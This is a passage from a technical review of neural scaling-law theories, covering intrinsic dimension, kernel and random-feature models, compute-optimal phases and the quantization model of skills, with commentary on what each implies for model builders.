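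Variance-limited scaling, which has an exponent of exactly 1, occurs when the other resource is the bottleneck and sets the level that the loss approaches. Both kinds of scaling can occur with data or with model size, which gives four regimes.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small model | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width of the model | A small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |
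| Data | A very large model | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |
| Model size | A very large dataset | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |

The team confirmed the exponent of 1 by growing the dataset for networks of about a thousand parameters, and by widening networks to as many as 11,585 units while training them on 100 examples. The exponent held across several architectures, datasets and types of loss. Parameters grow as the square of the width, so an exponent of 1 in width is 1/2 in parameters. Builders of large models usually work nearer the resolution-limited regimes. There, the data exponent followed 4/d when student networks imitated teacher networks with two to nine inputs, but the team called the relationship "less clear" on real images.

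In one of their image experiments, the team merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, into broader and broader categories. The loss changed, but the exponent for data did not. In another, they added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10, and the exponent changed considerably. They inferred that networks mostly learn the shape of the input data, regardless of its labels. Sharma and Kaplan had defined the surface more narrowly, as containing only the features that matter for the task, and under that definition merging classes might have been expected to lower the dimension. For builders, this hints that relabelling data is unlikely to improve the exponent, while changing the inputs might.

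Bahri and colleagues also derived resolution-limited exponents from kernels, which are fixed measures of similarity between inputs. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) likewise connects intrinsic dimension to the spectrum of the data.

### Smoothness, tokens and training

The derivation assumes that the target function is smooth. The general formula for the exponent is 2β/d, where β measures that smoothness and d is the dimension of the data. A β of 1 gives 2/d and a β of 2 gives Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d, so a builder who knew the dimension exactly would still need to know β to predict the exponent. Havrilla and Liao concede that a better estimate of β would probably improve their predictions.

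*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) considers what happens when the data are rough. In a turbulent fluid, for example, the difference in speed between two points grows only as the cube root of the distance between them. The paper describes roughness with a number h, equal to 1 for smooth data and 1/3 for turbulence, and reduces the exponent to 4h/d. Havrilla and Liao's formula gives a smaller exponent, 2h/d, because linear pieces have no advantage over constant ones when a function has no definite slope. The example shows that dimension alone cannot determine the exponent, though nobody in this exchange claims that text is as rough as turbulence.

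Succi and colleagues also argue that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1, so making models ever larger will use an unsustainable amount of energy. But this treats the lower bound on the exponent, 4 divided by the dimension, as its exact value. In one of Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, the task had three separate parts with three inputs each. The measured dimension was about 9, yet the exponent was about three times 4/9, so a high measured dimension doesn't have to mean that a model improves slowly.

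Text raises a different difficulty because it consists of separate tokens, with no smooth path from "cat" to "dog". The usual reply is that the surface lies in the network's activations, which are continuous, rather than in the text. The derivation can then still apply, but the dimension depends partly on the model used to measure it. Sharma and Kaplan found that it varied by only about 10% with network size in their artificial tasks and on CIFAR-10. On the Pile, a large collection of text, however, Havrilla and Liao's estimate rose from 15.6 with a 410-million-parameter model to 20.0 with a 12.8-billion-parameter one. Cagnetta and colleagues avoid this problem by computing exponents from statistics of the text itself.

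The theory also leaves out training. It describes how well the best possible network of a given size could do, and training may not find that network. Havrilla and Liao construct a transformer that can reach any accuracy with a depth that depends only on the logarithm of d, but they set its parameters by hand. Sharma and Kaplan studied well-trained models with plentiful data because that was the simplest case, and they say that explaining how loss falls with compute would require an account of optimization. Even in their artificial tasks, the power law eventually broke down, apparently because training failed.

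### What a builder could do with a dimension

A measured dimension would have to be very precise to be useful for forecasting. At an exponent of 0.35, an error of 0.01 in the exponent corresponds to a third of one dimension, and existing estimates for text differ by far more than that. Measuring the dimension also requires training runs. Havrilla and Liao trained a model on the full training set, for up to 200,000 steps, before measuring its activations. A builder could put similar effort into training a few smaller models and estimate the exponent directly.

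Builders seem to have missed some of what the theory implies about allocation. If model size and data both have an exponent of 4/d, the best model size grows as C^0.5, whatever d is. Bahri and colleagues published their theory in 2021, when builders were still following Kaplan's C^0.73, and the Chinchilla study found a value close to 0.5 a year later. But the theory would have been an unreliable basis for such an expensive decision. In Havrilla and Liao's version, the data exponent is always smaller than the model-size exponent, and with a model-size exponent of 0.34 the best size would grow as only C^0.43. In most measurements, including Kaplan's fits and the refitted Chinchilla formula, data has the larger exponent. Sharma and Kaplan had already remarked that this ran against classical expectations.

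Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, extends the theory to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The guaranteed error falls with the number of active parameters, with the same exponent, 2β/d, as in an ordinary network. This suggests that builders of such models should balance data against active parameters rather than total parameters. However, Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents this worst-case guarantee as a conservative baseline, not a prediction of what training will achieve.

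Builders would gain the most from a lower dimension. Suppose text had 12 dimensions and a new architecture could represent it in 10. Under 4/d, the exponents for model size and data would rise from 1/3 to 2/5, and the exponent for compute from 1/6 to 1/5, so the new architecture's advantage would grow with scale.

It is uncertain whether architecture can do this. Sharma and Kaplan noted that LSTMs and transformers had similar exponents, and took this as a sign that the dimension is mainly a property of the dataset and the task. Later work found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which counts against that reading. Sharma and Kaplan also predicted that the best architectures would have the lowest dimension, and cited earlier work in which better image classifiers had lower dimensions. But low dimension might be a by-product of good training rather than its cause,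 and they left it to others to measure both the dimension and the exponent across architectures.

Bahri and colleagues suggested exponents and intrinsic dimension as possible targets for neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. They had found that wider networks had better data exponents on CIFAR-10, up to a certain width, while depth mattered less. *NAS-LID* (2022), for example, later used a local version of intrinsic dimension to make architecture search more efficient. Its goal was not to find a design whose loss falls faster with scale, and no search seems to have produced such a design by minimizing dimension. In the abstract of a later talk, *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Bahri wrote that "a prescriptive theoretical framework" for what governs scaling was still lacking.

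## What do kernel and other solvable models tell a builder?

The manifold theory gets its exponent by counting regions on a surface. Another group of theories simplifies the network enough to calculate its loss exactly. In these models, the features (the quantities a network computes from an input before making a prediction) are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. Learning then becomes a kind of linear regression, so theorists can work out how the loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the length of training.

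### From the spectrum to the loss

Kernel regression is the simplest case. It predicts the label of a new input by combining the labels of the training examples, giving more weight to those that are more similar to the input according to the kernel. Every kernel corresponds to a list of patterns in the data, each with a strength that measures how much the inputs vary along it. The list of strengths is called the spectrum. In a set of photographs, overall brightness might be a strong pattern and the grain of a wooden table a weak one. Kernel regression learns patterns roughly in order of strength, because weaker patterns take more examples to detect.

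Suppose that the i-th pattern has strength i^(-(1+α)), and that the quantity to predict depends about equally on every pattern. Each pattern the model has missed then adds its own strength to the squared error. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, give a short version of the calculation that follows. If the model has captured the first k patterns, the remaining error is

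Σ_{i>k} i^(-(1+α)) ≈ ∫_k^∞ x^(-(1+α)) dx = k^(-α)/α

In these models, a power law in the data produces a power law in the loss. N features can represent at most N independent patterns, and D examples can determine at most D of them, so k, the number of patterns the model learns, is about the smaller of N and D.

| Patterns captured | Error left if α = 1/3 | Error left if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 5.8% |
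| 100 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 0.006% |

An α of 1/3 is close to the model-size exponent of 0.35 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. When α is 1/3, the tenth pattern is 4.6% as strong as the first, and the thousandth is 0.01% as strong. Each weak pattern matters little, but there are so many that those beyond the thousandth still account for 8.3% of the total strength. Halving the error always takes eight times as many patterns.

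In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully checked whether real data have such a spectrum. They used small colour photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers, and Wikipedia text in which GPT-2's embedding table turned each token into 768 numbers. In both cases, the strengths followed a power law from about the tenth pattern onwards, over a few orders of magnitude. Adding examples extended the power law to more patterns, up to the number of numbers in each input. Passing the photographs through a layer of random ReLU units extended it further, but a linear layer did not. When all patterns are equally strong, the same kind of model shows no scaling law.

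### The manifold as a spectrum

The spectral account contains the manifold account as a special case. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the patterns of a typical kernel resemble waves, and the longest waves are the strongest. The number of distinct waves longer than s is about s^(-d), the same as the number of regions of width s in Sharma and Kaplan's argument. Suppose the waves with lengths near s have a combined strength of s^p, where p measures the smoothness of the problem. A model that has captured the first k waves has then reached a wavelength of k^(-1/d), and the error left is about

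s^p = k^(-p/d)

This is the earlier result with α = p/d. Setting p to 4 gives Sharma and Kaplan's 4/d, which equals the table's α of 1/3 for a 12-dimensional surface.

Maloney and colleagues tested the connection in the opposite direction. They generated artificial data with a chosen α and estimated its dimension from how quickly the distance between neighbouring points shrank as they added points. The dimension was about 12/α, regardless of how many patterns the data contained. The exponent is therefore inversely proportional to the dimension, as the manifold theory predicts, but the constant is 12 instead of 4. A builder who measured a dimension of 12 in these data and applied 4/d would predict an exponent of 1/3, while the true exponent is 1.

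Measuring the spectrum is therefore more direct, and it doesn't require a smooth surface. But a builder still has to choose between the spectrum of the raw data and that of the network's features. The random ReLU layer slightly lowered α, so the two give different answers. Maloney and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that better architectures preserve the data's power law more faithfully. If they are right, designers could aim to preserve it.

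### Balancing parameters and data

In the model that Maloney, Roberts and Sully solved, each example consists of M hidden numbers, and the variance of the i-th follows the power law i^(-(1+α)). The learner must predict a label that depends on all M numbers from only N random mixtures of them. It fits its weights to D examples, with a penalty on large weights. The N mixtures stand in for the N parameters of a network, because in an extremely wide network trained by gradient descent, each parameter acts like one fixed feature, the sensitivity of the output to that parameter.

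When M is much larger than both N and D, and the penalty has its best value, simulations closely follow

L = L₀·(1/N + 1/D)^α

If the product ND is fixed, the loss is lowest when N equals D, so parameters and data should grow in proportion. Under the formula, a builder gains little by increasing only one of them. Starting from N = D with α = 1/3, making the model infinitely large would reduce the loss by only 21%, the same as doubling both N and D.

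This advice depends on the penalty. Without it, the exact loss contains the factor 1/(1 − N/D) when N is below D. This factor grows without limit as N approaches D, because the model fits random quirks of its examples. The loss is therefore highest at the split that works best with the penalty. Stopping training early has much the same effect as the penalty.

An increase in N or D stops helping when the usable part of the power law ends. Normally the other resource sets that limit and the loss levels off, but the number of inputs per example can also set it. In one simulation, the team discarded most of the hidden numbers and passed the rest through 5,000 random ReLU units. The spectrum of the features grew longer, yet the loss levelled off once the number of examples reached the number of inputs. On handwritten sevens and nines, with 784 pixels per image, the loss kept falling well beyond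 784 examples. A long spectrum is therefore not enough for a forecast, because the extra patterns must also help predict the label, as they seem to in real images but did not in the artificial data.

If both N and D exceed M, the model has captured every pattern. The loss drops to zero if the labels are exact, and falls as 1/D if they contain independent noise. For a builder whose exponent had been 1/3, the second case would be a large and sudden improvement in the returns to data. A curve fitted below M gives no hint of this change. Maloney and colleagues suggest that experimenters estimate M for language by adding a term to the fitted formula:

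L = L₀·[(1/N + 1/D)^α − (1/M)^α]

This would be difficult in practice because the new term is a constant well below M, so a fit could not distinguish it from a change in the irreducible loss. The team also doubts that independent label noise describes text well.

### Adding training time

That model assumes training runs to completion, so a builder with limited compute cannot use it to decide when to stop. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) follows the same kind of learner through gradient descent. In it, the strength of pattern i falls as i^(-b), and the pattern's contribution to the target falls as i^(-a). When the target depends equally on all patterns, a and b are both 1 + α.

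Gradient descent corrects the error in a pattern at a rate proportional to the pattern's strength, so pattern i takes about i^b steps to learn. After t steps the model has learned about t^(1/b) patterns. Adding up the contributions of the rest gives

L ≈ t^(-(a-1)/b) when training time is the limit, and L ≈ N^(-(a-1)) when model size is

The formula for size also holds for the number of examples. The formula changes for very easy tasks, where a exceeds 2b + 1, but the team considers these rare in natural data. If the strengths have a finite sum, b is above 1, so loss falls more slowly with steps than with parameters.

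Compute here is N·t. The best allocation makes the two limits equal, so N = t^(1/b), and therefore

t ∝ C^(b/(1+b)), N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)), L ∝ C^(-(a-1)/(1+b))

If α is 1/3, a and b are both 4/3. Steps then grow as C^(4/7) and parameters as C^(3/7), so a model trained with 100 times the compute should have about 7 times the parameters and train for 14 times the steps. Loss falls as C^(-1/7). When the batch size is fixed and the model sees each token only once, more steps mean more tokens, so the builder should raise the number of tokens per parameter as compute grows. This ratio should rise faster when the spectrum is steeper. At b = 2, 100 times the compute calls for 22 times the steps but only 4.6 times the parameters.

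Bordelon and colleagues also use the model to compare one large network with an ensemble of smaller networks whose predictions are averaged. Averaging removes the random differences between networks, but the ensemble still misses patterns that all of them are too small to represent. They therefore recommend the larger network when compute is equal. They also find that the harm from reusing data builds up gradually. The gap between training loss and test loss is proportional to 1/D early on, then grows at a rate that depends on the task. A larger dataset delays this growth.

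### Why the best allocation changes between phases

Real training estimates each step from a small random batch, which adds noise. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, included this noise and found that the best allocation can follow several different rules. They split the loss into four parts:

- Capacity error comes from the part of the target that N features cannot represent, however long training lasts.
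- Ordinary learning error comes from patterns that the features represent well but the model has not yet learned.
- Distortion error arises because random features smear some of the strong patterns across many weak directions, which training corrects only slowly.
- Noise error comes from the randomness of the batches.

The part that contributes most to the loss can change during training. The best model size for a given compute budget is the one that makes two of the parts equal when the compute runs out. Which two differs between phases and depends on b and on another exponent, c, which measures how quickly the target's squared weights on the patterns fall. In the notation of Bordelon and colleagues, c = a − b, and c is zero when the target depends equally on every pattern.

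| Phase | Spectrum and target | Parts that balance | Best model size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | b > 1, c < 1 | Ordinary learning and capacity | C^(1/(1+b)) | C^(-(b+c-1)/(1+b)) |
| II | b > 1, c between 1 and b | Ordinary learning and distortion | C^(c/(b+c)) | C^(-(b+c-1)/(b+c)) |
| III | b > 1, c > b | Noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(-(1-1/(2b))) |
| Ib | b < 1, c < 1, b + c > 1 | Ordinary learning and capacity | C^(1/2) | C^(-(b+c-1)/2) |
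| IVa | b from 0.59 to 1, c > 1 | Noise and capacity | C^(1/2) | C^(-b/2) |

Two further phases, Ic and IVb, occupy the region where c is above 1 and b is below 0.59, and have more complicated exponents. In Phase Ia, distortion and noise are unimportant, and the rule agrees with that of Bordelon and colleagues. In that phase, a builder should train each model until it has almost reached its limit. In Phases II and III, the builder should stop earlier, when distortion starts to slow progress, and spend the remaining compute on a larger model. If b is 2 and compute rises a hundredfold, the best model becomes 4.6 times larger when c is 0.5, 7.2 times larger when c is 1.5, and 10 times larger when c is 3.

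A different optimizer might improve the exponents in Phases III and IV, where the noise of the training algorithm helps set them. It would not help in the same way in Phases I and II, where the features are the limit.

### What builders already knew

Most of this advice reached builders after experiments had given it to them.

| Advice | Theory | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grow parameters and data in proportion | Maloney and colleagues, October 2022 | Chinchilla, March 2022 |
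| Grow steps faster than parameters | Bordelon and colleagues, 2024 | A slight tendency in the Chinchilla fits, 2022 |
| Prefer a larger model to an ensemble | Bordelon and colleagues, 2024 | Experiments by Vyas and colleagues, 2023 |
| Grow model size as C^(1/2) for a wide range of data | Paquette and colleagues, 2024 | Chinchilla, 2022 |
| Expect the slope to change when N and D pass M | Maloney and colleagues, October 2022 | None |

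Only the last row contains a prediction that no fit had made, and it remains untested because nobody knows M for text. Maloney, Roberts and Sully acknowledge that their balanced growth matches the Chinchilla result. Their model explains why the ratio of data to parameters should stay constant, but it doesn't supply the ratio itself, which is the number a builder needs most. The model's ratio is one example per parameter, while the Chinchilla study recommends about 20 tokens per parameter.

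Whether the theory agrees with the empirical fits also depends on which fit is used. Bordelon and colleagues point to the small asymmetry in the Chinchilla study. Its lowest estimate of the exponent for the growth of model size, 0.46, would correspond to a b of about 1.2. But the refitted formula gives 0.51, which would need a b just below 1, and there the model no longer predicts that training steps should grow faster than parameters. Even before the refit removed this match, it was weak support, because the theory could have accommodated almost any exponent below a half.

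The C^(1/2) rule has a similar weakness. Paquette and colleagues found it in three phases that cover much of their diagram, and suggest that it may be universal. Yet in language models, the exponent relating loss to compute is only about 1/6. By the formulas above, this exponent is always above 1/2 in Phase III and above 0.29 in Phase IVa, so it can be 1/6 only in the third phase, Ib, when b + c is 4/3. Phase Ib requires the number of patterns in the data to grow with the model, which is an odd assumption for a fixed body of text.

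Solvable models can be more useful to builders for checking their methods. In one simulated case, Paquette and colleagues knew that the true exponent for the best model size was 0.5. Two of the Chinchilla study's fitting methods gave 0.508 and 0.525 when applied to the simulated runs. The methods work well, but an error of 0.025 would make a model about 40% too large after a millionfold increase in compute. Paquette and colleagues also found that a day of computing on one high-end graphics processor was too little for the exponents to settle. Near the boundary between two phases, the exponents kept drifting over very long ranges. A builder could therefore fit a straight line to clean data and still measure a slope that will change at larger scales.

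### Fixed features and learned ones

The main objection to all three models is that their features never change. A language model learns its own features during training, and this is widely thought to be why deep networks outperform kernels. Maloney, Roberts and Sully reply that their model reproduces both the power law and the plateau without any feature learning, so feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. Their argument is reasonable as an explanation of why power laws appear, but the evidence suggests that feature learning does matter for the exponents, which a builder would use.

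Bordelon and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained to separate animals from objects. They measured the spectrum of each network's kernel before training and found that b was about 2, while the share of the task left unexplained after k patterns fell as k^(-0.15). From these two numbers, their formula gives a compute exponent of 0.15/3, or 0.05. This prediction was excellent for networks restricted to their initial features, and it required no fitted loss curve. But when they trained the same kind of network normally, its loss fell substantially faster. The kernel kept changing throughout training, so no measurement made at the start could have given the right exponent.

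A builder could instead measure the kernel after training, but as with intrinsic dimension, having to train first removes most of the advantage. For forecasting, the fixed-feature formula is too pessimistic by an unknown amount. Whether learned features can reliably raise the exponent is a separate question.

These models also lack attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weight earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Some theorists have begun to study simplified versions, and Enoch and Dohmatob cite a solvable self-attention model that Lyu and colleagues published in 2025. But results about a simplified attention layer do not necessarily hold for a full transformer.

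### Hierarchies, rare features and pairs of words

Three models from 2026 each bring the theory closer to language in one respect. In Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, the learner has to discover its features. The inputs are d random numbers. The target combines hidden features, each a polynomial of degree q in the inputs, and the weight of the i-th feature falls as i^(-γ). A feature becomes detectable when its weight exceeds the noise in the data, which is about √(d^q/n) for n examples. Finding feature i therefore takes about

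n_i ∝ d^q·i^(2γ)

examples. If γ is 1, the tenth feature needs a hundred times as much data as the first. Each discovery is abrupt, but the total error comes from all the features still missing, and for γ above 1/2 it falls smoothly as n^(-(1-1/(2γ))).

This is the same sum over missing patterns as before, except that the learner has found the patterns itself. With 100 inputs and features of degree 2, a fixed kernel needs on the order of 100 million examples, while the hierarchical method needs about 10,000. However, the method is designed for this particular structure and extracts the layers one after another from random Gaussian data. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues show that a learner can benefit from hierarchy, but not that ordinary transformer training finds the features in this way.

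Language also contains features that are informative but rare. Sous and Winer give the example of "pheochromocytoma", the name of an unusual tumour, which seldom appears but tells a reader a great deal when it does. In their model, feature j is present in an example with probability j^(-(1+r)), so a larger r makes features rarer. No model, however large, can learn a feature that never appears in its training data. When r is positive, the number of distinct features in D examples grows only about as fast as D^(1/(1+r)). If r is 1, 10,000 examples contain about 177 distinct features.

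The exponent for data is then smaller than the exponent for model size by a factor of 1 + r, so the builder should make the dataset grow faster than the model. With r = 1, the best dataset size grows as the square of the number of parameters. The asymmetry remained when the team added a ReLU layer with frozen weights. The exponent was about 1.5 in all sweeps over model size and over data without rare features, but 1.2 in sweeps over data with rare features.

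The published Chinchilla constants have this asymmetry, but Kaplan's fits and the refitted formula have the opposite one. Rare features may well slow learning from text, but the best current fit is not evidence that this effect dominates. The model also predicts that a rare, very large feature can occasionally make training diverge, which is a reason to limit the size of each update, as builders were already doing with gradient clipping.

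Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) work with real text in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. A bigram model predicts each token from the one before it. Theirs represents the previous token by N fixed random numbers, and they ask how much accuracy the model loses by using this narrow representation. The answer depends on the exponent z in Zipf's law, which says that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to i^(-z). If z is above 1, the excess error falls as a power law in N, much as in the other models. If z is below 1 and the vocabulary is very large, increasing N barely reduces the excess error until N is comparable to the size of the vocabulary.

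They measured a z of 0.935 on Wikipedia text and 0.944 on a collection of web pages, both just below 1. With a z of 0.944 and plentiful data, the theory's full formula implies that GPT-2's width of 1,600 removes nearly half of the excess error for its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The theorem for very large vocabularies, taken literally, would imply that the same width is almost useless. It is misleading here because z is so close to 1 that a vocabulary of 50,000 is still far too small for the theorem to apply. In Enoch and Dohmatob's experiments on both collections, the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. A builder who wanted to use such a theory would therefore need to evaluate the full formula at the size of the planned model, not just use the exponent it approaches in the limit.

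## If loss falls one skill at a time, can builders tell which skill comes next?

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models learn separate pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta, such as continuing a numbered sequence or adding two numbers. These are more familiar to users than the patterns in a kernel's spectrum, most of which users wouldn't recognize. If the proposal is right, and if somebody could list the quanta in the order that models learn them, a builder could look up which ability comes next. A loss curve can't provide that, because it predicts only average loss.

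### Two exponents from one list

The theory makes three assumptions. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, with nothing in between. Models acquire the most useful quanta first, and scaling adds more of them in the same order. Finally, the usefulness of quanta follows a power law, so the k-th one helps with a fraction of tokens

p_k ∝ k^(-(1+α))

Suppose that each token depends on a single quantum, and that having the quantum lowers the loss on that token by a fixed amount. The reducible loss of a model with the first n quanta then comes entirely from tokens that need one of the others:

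L − E ∝ Σ_{k>n} p_k ∝ n^(-α)

This sum has the same form as the kernel models' sum over missing patterns, with frequency of use in place of strength. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α.

The exponent for data is smaller, because rare quanta have fewer examples. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so the last one the model learns is the one for which D·p_n = τ. This gives

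n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)) and L − E ∝ D^(-α/(1+α))

With α = 1/3, the thousandth quantum is useful 10,000 times less often than the first, so learning a thousand times as many quanta takes 10,000 times the data but only a thousand times the parameters. Doing so cuts the reducible loss tenfold. Michaud and colleagues expect the same data exponent when a model sees each token only once, if the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

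Marcus Hutter had already obtained this data exponent in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), using a toy model in which a learner knows a feature after seeing it once. Michaud and colleagues point out that this rule makes the loss depend heavily on luck. A feature expected to appear once is missing from about 37% of datasets, while one expected to appear 200 times almost never appears fewer than 100 times. Requiring well over one example before a feature counts as learned therefore gives a smoother loss curve.

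Unlike the manifold account, the theory links the two exponents without any adjustable parameter, so a builder who has measured the exponent for model size can calculate the one for data.

| Fit | Exponent for model size | Predicted exponent for data | Measured exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, published constants | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

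All three measured values are above the prediction. Michaud and colleagues noted that the published Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their formula than to the assumption that both exponents are equal, but the refit removes that support. They also compared results from many other studies and judged them too messy to confirm or contradict the model. In their own analysis of the open Pythia language models, the exponent for model size was 0.083, which implies 0.077 for training steps, but they measured only 0.037 to 0.06.

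The link between the exponents also implies how to divide compute between model size and data. Parameters and data allow the same number of quanta when D grows as N^(1+α), so with α = 1/3 the best model size grows as C^(3/7), or about C^0.43. Bordelon and colleagues' kernel model gives the same rule for such data. Neither prediction matches the refitted Chinchilla value of C^0.51.

### Sudden gains and smooth curves

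Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on a task built to satisfy their assumptions. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Only one control bit is on, and it determines which three task bits matter. The network must decide whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits gives no clue to the answer, so a partial solution is useless. The team made the frequency of the i-th most common of the 500 subtasks proportional to i^(-1.4), which makes α 0.4. The most common subtask accounts for about a third of the examples, and the hundredth for about one in 1,800.

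Networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units were trained on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, as a power law. Sudden gains on individual skills can therefore add up to a smooth curve like the one builders observe.

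Even in this favourable setting, the measured exponents differed from the predicted ones. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.29 and the team measured about 0.45, because rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than expected. A subtask ten times rarer than another needed about 6.5 times as many steps, not ten. The exponent for model size was below the predicted α when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was too high for small α, although the number of subtasks learned did grow as D^(1/(1+α)) when the team included those learned after the average test loss had started to rise.

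The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory would predict for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, just as height depends on many genes.

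That reply makes the theory hard to refute, since any gradual curve could be the sum of many jumps too small to see. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run at each model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. Unlike losses in the parity tasks, the losses on individual tokens did not split into solved and unsolved groups. Losses near zero were the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens to which the models gave a probability between about 1/30 and 1/1,000.

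The team looked for quanta directly by grouping tokens with similar gradients. A token's gradient lists how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each parameter. If a model uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so the team used only the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens. Many of the resulting 400 groups made sense. Most contained a single token, usually predicted for the same reason each time, but one contained many different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence.

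If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the quanta's frequencies. From the exponent of 0.083, the team expected the size of the k-th largest group to fall as k^(-1.08). Combining runs with different numbers of groups, they measured k^(-1.24) between the 100th group and the 1,000th. They called the measurement "quite imprecise", with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more in the exponent. On the parity tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

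The expected value is doubtful too. The exponent of 0.083 is close to Kaplan's 0.076, which came from a fit without an irreducible loss. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would imply k^(-1.35). A measurement of −1.24 with an error of 0.2 is consistent with both scaling exponents, even though one is four times the other. The grouping is good evidence that gradients contain information about skills, but weak evidence that the frequencies of those skills set the scaling exponent.

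### Whether skills wait their turn

Michaud and colleagues assume that skill frequencies follow a power law without explaining why. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive the power law from percolation theory, which describes how randomly linked sites form clusters. Brill represents every possible input as a point on a many-dimensional grid and links two neighbouring inputs if the same function handles both. He treats the links as random because a general-purpose learner has no built-in knowledge of how its inputs are arranged. Each cluster of linked inputs corresponds to one skill.

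With few links all the clusters are small, and with many links one giant cluster contains most of the inputs. At the threshold between these cases there are clusters of every size, and in six or more dimensions the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(-5/2). The share of inputs in clusters of size s or larger then falls as s^(-1/2). Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this share, so the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(-2). This is the power law that the quanta model needs, with α = 1.

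The ranking step looks mistaken. The rank k of a cluster of size s is the number of clusters at least that large, which falls as s^(-3/2). Sizes then fall only as k^(-2/3), which would make α negative and remove the scaling law. Brill's exponents are also high for language, since an α of 1 implies a data exponent of 1/2, compared with 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. For model size, Brill counts independent degrees of freedom and leaves open how to convert them into parameters. The paper's tests use toy datasets generated from percolation simulations.

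Brill's account of how a network learns a skill is independent of the ranking and differs from that of Michaud and colleagues. Each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4, so a network can model the cluster's function more or less finely, as in the manifold theory. The best network devotes its capacity to the largest cluster at first. As the gains there diminish, it also starts on the second, then the third, always adding capacity where it lowers the loss most. For a network of ReLU units and an α of 1, the k-th cluster receives capacity in proportion to 1/k, so the tenth skill gets a tenth as much as the first while both are still improving. Abilities would then grow gradually and in parallel, and no skill would arrive all at once. When there are enough links for a giant cluster to form, Brill's model becomes the manifold theory.

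When a network learns each skill also depends on the optimizer. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu, Michaud and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long, as it would have if learning speed were proportional to frequency. This was because the network made rapid progress on the rarer task as soon as it had finished the common one. The team named this the Domino effect.

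They explain it with three models of decreasing detail. The Geometry model represents each skill as a direction in parameter space and simulates how an optimizer moves along these directions. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn a skill is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. The team also tried an optimizer that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient. The common skill determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it, and then the rare skill does. The rare skill therefore takes about twice as long to learn, however rare it is. Adam, a widely used optimizer, gave results between those of the other two. This may be why Michaud and colleagues, who trained their parity networks with Adam, measured a factor of 6.5 instead of ten.

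The Resource model replaces these details with a competition between skills for a share of each update. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, then

rate of progress on skill i ∝ p_i·u_i / (Σ_j p_j·u_j + N₀)

where N₀ stands for the share that goes to waste. It follows that u_i^(1/p_i) is the same for every skill at any given time. When a network has completed 99% of a common skill, it has completed 37% of one that is a tenth as frequent, and 4.5% of one that is a hundredth as frequent. The Domino model goes a step further and lets skills follow one another in strict sequence, which is reasonable when their frequencies are very unequal. Sequences also arise when one skill is a component of another. Liu and colleagues obtain Chinchilla-style scaling laws from the Geometry model, and report that simple changes to training algorithms inspired by these models made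 training faster.

### Forecasting a named skill

Michaud and colleagues suggest that a builder could forecast an ability by estimating how often the ability would help predict the training text. Nobody seems to have published such a forecast for a named skill and then checked it against a larger model. A forecast like this, if it worked, would help builders and anyone who has to prepare for a dangerous ability before a model has it.

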